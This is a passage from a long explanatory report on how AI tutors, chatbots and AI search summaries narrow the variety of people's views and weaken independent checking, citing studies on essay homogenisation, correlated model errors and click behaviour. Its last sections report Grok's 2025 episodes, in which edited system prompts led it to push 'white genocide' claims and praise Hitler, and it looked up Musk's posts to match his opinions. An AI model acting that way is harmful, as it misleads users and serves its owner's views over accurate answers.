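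Peru has also tried an earlier technology that was expected to transform schools. The One Laptop per Child programme gave pupils computers, but researchers who studied hundreds of Peruvian schools found that it did not improve pupils' cognitive skills or academic results. An AI tutor does much more than a laptop, but this result is a good reason to measure what pupils learn as well as how many have access.

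### Rewriting 1,375 student essays

Many students use an ordinary assistant to improve work they have already written. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, tested what this might do to the variety of their essays. They started with 1,375 student essays on either the advantages of limiting car use or the American electoral college, and compared three conditions:

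- The students' original essays.
- An equal number of essays that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote by itself.
- The students' essays after GPT-5-mini had rewritten them.

The model rewrote every essay three times. One prompt simply asked it to improve the essay. Another told it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments with rebuttals and connect the paragraphs better, while keeping the student's perspective. The last let it rewrite the essay in its own way. A larger model, GPT-5, then scored all 6,875 texts on overall quality and on five features of their structure. The researchers measured homogenisation by the change in the variance of these scores across essays:

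change in variance = (variance after rewriting ÷ variance before) − 1

For example, the standard deviation of cohesion scores (how well an essay's parts connect) fell from 0.47 to 0.22 with the simple prompt. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it fell to 22% of its original value.

| Feature | "Improve this essay" | Specific instructions | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
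| Departure from standard essay templates | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Some of this homogenisation is welcome. With the simple prompt, the average cohesion score of the least cohesive third of essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while that of the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. But teachers might regret the change in the essays that had departed most from a standard template, whose average score for originality of structure fell from 2.86 to 2.05.

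Inoshita and colleagues consider the result for depth of argument the most important. Vague requests made the scores more alike and specific instructions made them more varied, so they conclude that homogenisation depends on how students use AI. Specific instructions probably do deepen some essays more than others, but the coarse scale may explain much of the contrast. With the simple prompt the average depth was 3.04, so if GPT-5 mostly gave whole numbers, nearly every essay must have scored 3, though those essays could still have made quite different arguments. With specific instructions the average was 3.36, which suggests a mixture of 3s and 4s. If a share *p* of essays score 4 and the rest score 3, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.04 for the first average and 0.23 for the second. The actual variances were 0.04 and 0.14.

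The score measures how many viewpoints each essay contains, not whether different essays contain different ones, so greater variance in it also doesn't mean that students disagreed more. Specific instructions raised the average score from 1.62 to 3.43, but every student could have received the same two counterarguments. The comparison of human and AI essays in *Argument Collapse* suggests that many students would receive the same ones.

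All three prompts also moved the essays far from the students' own writing. On the five structural features together, the average rewritten essay was more than twice as far from the average student essay as from the average AI essay. This was true even when the model was instructed to keep the student's perspective.

The free rewrite kept the least of the student's work and received the highest marks, raising average quality from 2.69 to 4.74 on a six-point scale. The simple prompt raised it to 4.55 and specific instructions to 4.23. The model that graded the essays came from the same family as the model that rewrote them, and may have favoured its style. But if schools grade essays with similar models, students who want good marks will have a reason to hand the whole task to AI.

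No students took part in the rewriting. In practice, a student might reject half the changes or ask for several more rounds. The experiment shows what happens to a class's essays if everyone pastes in a draft and hands in the result, but not what the students would have thought or learned.

### Seminars at Yale

A seminar, unlike an essay, depends on students hearing one another's ideas. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots are reshaping classroom debates, raising concerns over homogenised discussion* summarises what Yale students told CNN about their classes. They said classmates upload the readings to a chatbot before class, and some type in the professor's question during the discussion and read out the reply. One student, whom CNN called Amanda, said many classmates now arrive with polished points but make nearly the same arguments in nearly the same words. Another, whom CNN called Sophia, thought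 people prepare scripts because they are insecure about gaps in their understanding.

This is testimony from a few people at one university. Nobody recorded the seminars before and after chatbots became available, and students may remember earlier discussions as livelier than they were. Still, their explanation is plausible, because if ten people ask models the same question and the models tend to give the same answer, the class will hear that answer several times.

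Some students in such a class may benefit from AI. A senior called Jessica said that it helps her put her ideas into coherent sentences in an economics seminar where the professor calls on students without warning, and she might say less without it. Thomas Chatterton Williams, a visiting professor, thought AI can "raise the floor" of a discussion of difficult material while suppressing eccentric or original ideas. The essay experiment found much the same pattern, with more cohesion but less originality of structure.

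Students who avoid AI said they lose out too, because they hear less variety from their classmates. Each student can gain from using a chatbot while the seminar gets worse, much as happened with the five guesses about a school budget. A student who considers only their own performance has little reason to stop. Teachers can change this, and some are trying. Williams has moved to handwritten in-class work and oral exams, while the philosophy professor Sun-Joo Shin now gives more weight to exams and presentations. These assessments show what students can do without help, but they do not by themselves restore variety to discussions.

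### A tutor that argues with students

In the autumn of 2022, Dan Wang, a professor at Columbia Business School, noticed that his class discussions were becoming uniform and suspected that students were copying answers from chatbots. ChatGPT came out only late that term, so it can't explain everything he noticed. He responded by building a chatbot called CAiSEY with two of the school's graduates, rather than banning chatbots. Students talk to CAiSEY aloud before class, and it questions their assumptions, points out fallacies and criticises their reasoning without supplying an answer.

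Such a tutor might preserve variety by asking students to defend their own answers. Suppose 40 students have to decide whether a supermarket chain should open a bank. If they ask an ordinary chatbot, most may adopt its recommendation. If a tutor asks each of them to defend their own, they can drop their weakest reasons and still reach different recommendations. But a tutor whose objections all favored the same side would still make the students' views more alike, since adults in the trial by Zhu and colleagues softened their views when an assistant argued against them.

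The evidence so far comes mostly from Columbia, which says that about 3,000 students at ten business schools have used CAiSEY. Students using an early version spent an average of 22 minutes on each assignment, and more than 93% called the experience "great". The school reports that students came to class more ready to debate and more open to opposing views. Wang found that students covered a broader range of topics and had more varied ideas when they spoke to the tutor than when they typed. This is encouraging, but both groups used AI, so it doesn't show whether CAiSEY widens the range of arguments in a class. To test that, researchers would have to compare CAiSEY with an ordinary chatbot and with preparation without AI, then count the distinct arguments that students make.

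### Test scores and judgement

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI tutors change pupils' opinions or their ability to judge claims. In January 2026 Singer reported that teachers had few rigorous studies to guide them, and that research on the long-term effects on schoolchildren was only beginning. She cited a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University study which found that chatbots may weaken critical thinking, but it surveyed adults about their work. Tinna Arnardottir, a teacher in the Icelandic trial, said that students outside the trial "are trusting A.I. blindly". Her worry is reasonable, since she sees students every day, but it doesn't show how a school's AI tutor would affect them.

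The largest relevant survey is PISA 2025, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Students who said they did not use AI to draft written assignments scored higher than those who did (OECD, 2026). Among students who often used AI to help them learn, those who had been taught to assess AI-generated information tended to do better than those who had not. Neither result shows cause and effect, because students who find writing hard may turn to AI more often, and schools that teach pupils to assess information may be better in other ways.

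A rise in test scores would not be enough to show that pupils can tell when a tutor is wrong, either. Two pupils might both learn from a tutor how to calculate the area of a triangle and get full marks. If the tutor later leaves out the halving step, one pupil might copy the answer, while the other draws the triangle inside a rectangle, sees that it fills only half the space and rejects the answer. PISA's reading test includes some questions about whether a source is credible, so better reading scores could partly reflect better judgement, but the overall score combines those questions with many others.

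Researchers could test pupils' judgement directly by giving them true and false claims, some from the tutor, and letting them look for evidence. They would record whether pupils checked the claims, what evidence they used and whether they reached the right conclusion. They would have to repeat the test without the tutor, in case pupils had learned to rely on it. To study opinions, they would also ask questions on which reasonable people differ and report the spread of answers within each class.

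El Salvador could run such a study as its programme grows. It cannot give every school a tutor at once, so it could choose the next schools by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. This would also show whether the gains in reading and mathematics are real, though it would measure the effect of the whole programme rather than the tutor alone. If Bukele keeps to his timetable, every public school will have joined by early 2028, leaving none for comparison.

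## One answer in place of a list of sources

A pupil who doubts a tutor can look the matter up, but looking things up is changing too. For most of its history, web search gave people a list of pages and left them to decide which to read and believe. An assistant gives one answer, which it composes from its training and often from pages it has just found. Someone who reads only that answer may miss a disagreement between the pages that they could have noticed by opening two of them.

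Getting one answer in place of a list of sources affects independent checking, which is testing a claim in a way that does not repeat its source's errors. If two friends heard a rumour from the same neighbour, asking the second friend does not independently check what the first one said.

### Eleven voters and one assistant

Eleven villagers have to decide whether the water in their well is safe. Each of them is right about such things 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. They go with the majority, which is right if at least six of them are:

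chance of a correct majority = sum, from *k* = 6 to 11, of C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*) = 92.2%

As before, C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 11. The group does much better than any of its members because six people seldom make the same mistake by chance. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, that chance falls toward zero.

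Now suppose that all 11 ask the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and believe it. Each villager becomes far more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls from 92.2% to 90%, because everyone now gives the same answer and the group is right only when the assistant is. An assistant that was right more than 92.2% of the time would make the group more accurate too.

The group's mistakes also become harder to notice. When most of the independent villagers are wrong, four or five people still have the right answer about 95% of the time, and they can press for another test of the water. All 11 independent villagers are wrong in about two votes in a million. If everyone follows the assistant, all 11 are wrong in one vote out of ten, and nobody objects. An assistant that was right 99% of the time would make fewer mistakes, but nobody would object to those either.

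The villagers would do best if only some of them asked the assistant. The table assumes that the assistant's errors are independent of the villagers' own.

| Villagers who follow the assistant | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 92.2% |
| 1 | 94.2% |
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 3 | 94.5% |
| 4 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 91.1% |
| 6 or more | 90.0% |

If two villagers follow the assistant, the effect is the same as giving one well-informed villager two votes. If six follow it, they form a majority and the other five votes can't change the result. But each villager who switches to the assistant goes from being right 70% of the time to 90%, so no one has a personal reason to hold back once two have switched. The Yale students who avoid AI for the sake of a better seminar face the same problem.

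### Variety in 70 million claims

How much variety people lose by asking an assistant depends partly on how varied its answers are. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 language models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons and marriage to the Falklands War and K-pop. They measured variety in four steps:

1. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests on every topic, such as a request for an essay about it. In all they collected 1.7 million answers.
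2. A language model broke the answers into about 70 million separate claims.
3. A program grouped claims with the same meaning, treating two claims as the same if each implied the other.
4. The researchers calculated a diversity score from the sizes of the groups.

The score comes from ecology, where it measures the variety of species in a place:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group *i*. A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of its claims and the others 10% each, it scores about 2.6. The researchers also trimmed the samples so that they were equally complete, since a model with many rare claims needs a larger sample to capture them all.

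The models dated from late 2022 to August 2025. In three of the four families tested, newer versions generally produced more varied claims than older ones. The exception was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Variety increased most with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

Every model scored lower for variety than a Google search. The top 40 pages for each topic scored 3,110 on average, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model, which makes the search results 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) said that GPT-5 gave 18.7% less varied information, but the correct figure is about 16%. Most models scored far lower than GPT-5, with an average of about 940 when they answered from training alone. Letting them look up web pages first raised this by about 70%. Larger models gave less varied information than smaller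 ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text.

The comparison slightly favors search, because hardly anyone reads 40 pages about the Falklands War. If most people open the first result, they read the same page, and search gives the public much less variety than its score suggests. The score also counts false claims, so a page full of mistakes would raise it. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and if the trend has continued, newer models may have closed some of the gap.

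For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English version significantly more for five of the countries, and did not reflect the local version more for any of them. This is troubling for anyone who wants to check an account of another country's history, because readers can find errors by comparing articles that different people wrote in different languages, but only if they hear about both.

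The researchers worry about "knowledge collapse", Andrew Peterson's term for a process in which people increasingly reach human knowledge through models that cover only part of it, and the rest gradually drops out of use. The process could reinforce itself. If AI-written pages fill the web, a model that looks things up will find other models' answers, and the 70% gain from looking things up could disappear. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that having a variety of models can slow this process. The rise in variety since 2022 is evidence that the models themselves have not been collapsing, but a study of models' answers cannot show whether the public knows a narrower range of things than it did.

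### How alike different models are

If each company's model gave a different narrow answer, people who used different assistants would still have something to argue about. To test whether models' answers differ, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 requests with no single right answer, based on real conversations with chatbots. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases.

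To compare whole answers, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Identical texts score 1. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

That contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because two answers about iPhone cases are bound to resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to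 three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. In a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues accept that the random pairs are only a guide to the scale.

The score can also be high for sentences that contradict each other, which is a weakness for anyone interested in what people believe. Wright and colleagues compared a sentence calling the American mathematician Claude Shannon the father of information theory with one denying it, and got a score of 0.94. Two models that disagreed about this would therefore look almost identical.

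Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett collected answers from people for *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), which neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor its critics did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that Wenger and Kenett found models' responses to creative tasks to be much more alike than people's. The comparison of essays in *Argument Collapse* had a similar result. So there is good reason to think that models are more alike than people are, though *Artificial Hivemind* is not the best evidence for it.

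Users can get more variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request for a metaphor reliably made the answers more varied. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. But users have to suspect that other answers exist before they ask for them, which is easier with metaphors than with the causes of a strike they have never heard of.

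### Asking a second model

Shared mistakes among models matter more for independent checking than shared metaphors, because people who all compare time to a river aren't wrong about anything. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

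Models from the same company shared more errors. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. This is evidence against the idea that competition between leading companies will give the public independent sources.

Suppose someone asks two assistants the same 100 questions. The first gets 20 wrong, and the second gets 10 of those 20 wrong. At the 60% rate, they give the same wrong answer to six. The user will see them disagree on 14 of the first assistant's 20 mistakes and will be falsely reassured on the other six. If the second assistant were as accurate as the first but made unrelated errors, it would miss only about four of the 20 and repeat the same wrong answer about once. A second assistant is worth asking, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When the two disagree, the user still has to find out which,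 if either, is right.

These figures may overstate the problem. Some wrong options are tempting, and people might choose the same ones. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case two models that both give the right answer count as having made the same mistake. This would happen most often with the most accurate models, which make few real mistakes. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones are more accurate. In this data, more accurate models shared more errors, so the figures may understate the problem for newer models.

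Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Wack and Warren used a Perplexity model to check Grok's verdicts, so their results could be distorted in the same way. Both bots confirmed the false story about Chinese cargo planes, and the flight-tracking data, unlike a third chatbot, would have been an independent check.

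### What happens to the clicks

A reader who wants to check a claim against its source usually starts by clicking a link. Google introduced AI summaries at the top of its search results in 2024, and two studies have since measured what people do when they see one.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults, covering 68,879 different searches in March 2025. When a page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source inside the summary in 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

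Google shows summaries more often for long searches and for questions, so the type of search could explain the difference. Someone who types "how long to boil an egg" may need only a number. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data, accounting for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits, and the differences remained. But the researchers make no claim about cause, and they reconstructed the result pages in April, so some people may have seen something different when they searched in March.

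An experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, gives much firmer evidence. They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries and moved the other results up. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure.

| Searches that would normally produce a summary | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
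|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The summaries therefore reduced clicks by 38%. In a later version of the analysis, the figure is 39.8%, according to Agarwal and Sen. On searches that produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension affected only the summaries. About 42% of searches produced a summary, so the reduction across all searches was closer to 15%. Almost all of the reduction came from summaries at the very top of the page.

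For a third group, the extension sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Those who stayed clicked even less, but many left the study or installed another extension to get round it, so some people evidently still want a list of sources.

Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking. More than half of these searches ended without a click even when there was no summary, and people who did click may have read one page and believed it. But they did at least learn who had written the page. A reader on a boiler manufacturer's website knows that the manufacturer is praising its own product, but may not find out where the praise came from if a summary repeats it in a neutral tone.

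People were equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw summaries. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that the summaries bring users little benefit. It also means satisfaction is a poor guide to what people miss, since they can't regret missing a disagreement between sources if they never knew about it.

### Whether people check what assistants tell them

Many AI users say they check the answers they get. In a survey of 1,000 American users, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that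 44% of chatbot users who click through want to verify facts. But in Britain, only one in four ChatGPT users said they followed links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

Records of what people do suggest that they click links in AI answers less often than they say. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links in them. If a third of people clicked a link in even half of their visits, about 17% of all visits would include a click. Pew recorded clicks in only 1% of visits. The two studies covered different countries, and Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

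Even people with a reason to check an AI assistant's references often don't. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to use nine assistants and judge whether the answers were accurate. With every assistant, the students opened or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references. With ChatGPT, where they did this most, they clicked on about 12%. The sample is tiny, and some students may have known the answers already, but the task called for checking and the references were in front of them.

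People may be less likely to question an answer that looks finished. In 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude produced something like a document or an app. Anthropic could see only what people typed to Claude, so it would have missed anyone who tested an app or looked up a figure elsewhere.

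The psychologist Steven Shaw and his colleague Gideon Nave measured what happens when people don't check a chatbot's answers, in three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Participants solved problems and could ask a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be wrong some of the time. In one experiment, people who asked it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, Futurism reports. People working alone got about 46% of answers right. This rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

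Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but surrender can pay. If a chatbot is right a share *r* of the time, and people go on treating it in the same way, their accuracy is:

0.71*r* + 0.31(1 − *r*)

This is higher than 46% when *r* is above 0.375, so on these problems even people who rarely questioned a chatbot would do better with one that was right only 40% of the time. Trusting a good assistant without checking is often sensible for an individual. But it harms the group, as it did in the village, because people who would have made different mistakes now make the same one and feel surer of it.

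Labels do not seem to be an easy remedy. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without a label giving its confidence or its sources. The labels slightly changed how accurate people thought the answer was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was right. People were sceptical about medical answers whatever the label said. Labels meant to help people decide when to check an answer could also discourage some of them from checking. In interviews, one user took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

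### When agreement comes too early

Independence also matters over time, because a group that agrees too soon may stop looking for better answers. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, scientists choose between two methods, one of which is slightly better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks more promising, then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

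If all scientists see each other's results, a run of bad luck can make the better method look worse to everyone. They all abandon it, and then nobody produces the new results that could correct the mistake. If scientists hear from only a few colleagues, somebody is likely to persist with the unpopular method long enough to show that it works. Such a group finds the truth more often, but takes longer. Strong initial opinions can also keep scientists from abandoning a good method too early. Combining the two is a mistake, because stubborn scientists who seldom hear from one another may go on disagreeing indefinitely. The variety has to be temporary, which is what "transient" means in the title.

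Zollman uses the example of stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected early in the twentieth century that bacteria caused ulcers, but most researchers dropped the idea after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and they were right. An AI assistant in 1960 would have reported, accurately, that experts blamed stomach acid. This wouldn't have harmed patients, whose doctors would have told them the same. But research could have suffered if every young doctor with a doubt had asked the assistant and let the matter drop.

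Real people also become more confident as their views become more alike. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and his colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border. The students answered each question five times, and some saw other people's estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate.

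The researchers also noticed that the truth tended to end up near the edge of the range of guesses, or outside it. This would mislead an official who consulted the group. If advisers' estimates run from 20 to 60, the official can see that nobody really knows, but if the advisers talk first and their estimates narrow to between 38 and 46, they will seem to know the answer.

The students in Lorenz's experiment saw estimates from people who knew no more than they did. A good assistant gives more accurate answers than most of its users would reach alone, so it should make their views more accurate as well as more alike, as it did with the school budget. But as in Lorenz's experiment, people will tend to become more confident when they find that everyone agrees with them, even though this agreement isn't confirmation if they all asked the same assistant.

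### Opinion was never independent

Voters have never had the independence Condorcet assumed. Long before AI assistants, people read the same newspapers, went to the same schools and repeated what their neighbours said. This is the best objection to the example of the well, and it changes the numbers a good deal.

Suppose that the 11 villagers get their opinions from three newspapers. Five read one, three read another and three read the last, and all of them believe what they read. Each paper is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Any two papers have enough readers for a majority, so the village is right whenever at least two papers are:

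0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

An assistant that is right 90% of the time now looks like a great improvement for the group as well as for each villager. But the three newspapers are all wrong together only 2.7% of the time, while the assistant leaves everybody wrong 10% of the time. It would have to be right 97.3% of the time to make unanimous errors as rare. Whether the newspapers' advantage outweighs the assistant's 12-point lead in accuracy depends on what happens after a mistake. The advantage matters little if the villagers have already drunk the water, but it matters a lot if they hold another vote next month.

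Unlike newspapers, assistants can also search while they answer, which made the models in the Copenhagen study much more varied, and they can link to their sources. If a million people see a summary and only 1% follow its links, 10,000 people still reach the sources. One of them may spot an error and publish a correction, which will help the other readers if the assistant finds it. Grok cited such a correction, the note under the airport video, although Community Notes has since lost many of the volunteers who wrote them.

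Assistants need people to keep producing pages for them to read. Many publishers depend on visitors from search engines for advertising income and subscriptions, and Agarwal and Sen warn that AI summaries weaken the incentive to produce good information. They think paying publishers for each cited link would help only a little, since links inside the summaries brought about 8% of clicks. *Business Insider*'s search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Google's summaries can't have caused all of that, since they arrived only in 2024. But if they continue to take readers from the sites they draw on, assistants will have fewer independent reporters to cite, and people will have fewer places to check an answer.

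## Who decides what the shared answer says

As people have fewer places to check an answer, it matters more who can change it. The owner of an assistant can alter its replies to millions of people by adding a sentence to its instructions, whereas a newspaper owner who wanted to slant the news needed willing editors.

### Four ways to change an answer

Suppose that a company wanted its assistant to side against the striking bus drivers in the earlier example. It could intervene at four points:

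- **Training data.** It could leave union newspapers out of the text from which the model learns.
- **Post-training.** It could tell the people who grade the model's answers to prefer those that mention the smashed windows.
- **Standing instructions.** Companies place a text called a system prompt ahead of every conversation. This one could tell the model to treat union statements as biased.
- **Search.** It could keep the union's website out of the pages that the assistant looks up.

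New training data requires a new model, which takes months, but a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

Outsiders can see little of how companies shape an assistant's answers. Companies seldom describe their training text or grading instructions in detail, and only a few publish their system prompts. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major companies that did, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. An assistant's links show which pages it used, but not which ones it passed over. Brandl, whose team ran the Danish voting quiz, told the University of Copenhagen that users therefore cannot verify why a chatbot recommends one party over another.

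### Grok in 2025

Grok is the best-documented case, because it replies in public and Musk often announces what he wants to change. In February 2025, users who asked to see its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI, and the company removed the instruction, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

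On 14 May, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. No evidence supports the claim that such a genocide is happening, but Musk and Trump had both promoted it. xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its prompts, review every change and have staff watch for problems around the clock. The change affected Grok's choice of subject more than its conclusions. When asked about a pitcher's pay, for example, Grok brought up the genocide story but added that South African courts and officials had called it "imagined".

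The July episode began in June, when Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *The New York Times* later used Grok's old instructions to test how it answered when asked which side had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer under the instructions from 16 May but named the left under those from 6 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

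On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please users. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. At the rate Mei and colleagues measured later that year, Grok would have posted about 136,000 replies in English in those 16 hours, though most would have been unrelated to Hitler.

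xAI's published prompts should have let outsiders check this explanation. But when the software developer Willison (2025) looked for one of the lines that xAI blamed, which told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, he couldn't find it anywhere in their history. The company had promised in May to publish its prompts, and by July the published set was incomplete.

Grok 4 came out the day after the Hitler posts. When asked for its opinion on subjects such as Israel and Gaza, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said that the model identified itself as an xAI product and looked up what the company or Musk had said so that its answer would match. If so, a chatbot can spread its owner's opinions without anyone instructing it to. On 15 July, xAI instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of Musk's stated beliefs.

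### Whether Grok was easy to steer

These events support two conclusions. One is that an owner can change everyone's answers overnight. *The New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under the instructions in force on different dates. By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. A version sold to businesses without these instructions was much more neutral, so the instructions probably caused the shift.

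The Argument concludes instead that steering is hard. It says the text that models learn from is so liberal that Musk has had little success in moving Grok away from liberal views, and that his attempts ended in a scandal and a retreat. The newspaper's test partly supports this. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion, moved to the left, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). Brookings gave Grok two political quizzes. Grok had moved to the right on one since earlier testing, but the other classed it as an "establishment liberal".

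Both conclusions can be right, because changing a model's whole outlook is harder than changing its answers on one subject. In July 2025, Grok gave misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version gave low birth rates instead. In the *Washington Post* test a year later, 40% of Grok 4.3's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, a larger share than gave only right-leaning ones. But on trans rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which matched Musk's own. The Decoder suspects that somebody intervened on that subject, though the match does not prove it.

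The retreat was also less complete than The Argument suggests. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims after the Hitler posts but restored it a week later.

Subtler changes than those of 2025 could escape public discussion because people might not notice them. Anyone could see that Grok was praising Hitler. But if a company changed how a private assistant described one tax, users would have nothing to compare the answer with. Most people in the autocomplete experiments did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Some companies' models may be harder to steer than Grok, however. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a small change to the system prompt could push other models into Nazism.

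### Voting advice and the sources behind it

A more recent test suggests that search can matter as much as instructions. On 21 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. It asked about each race three times and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Among answers that chose a Democrat or a Republican, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, according to 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*

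Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) leave out the refusals. Each model gave 1,437 answers:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Chose someone else | 13 | 24 |

Grok therefore recommended a Republican in 66% of all its answers, and GPT recommended a Democrat in 75%. The gap is still very large, but few voters would have encountered it, because Convovo tested the models through the programming interfaces that developers use to build products, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question.

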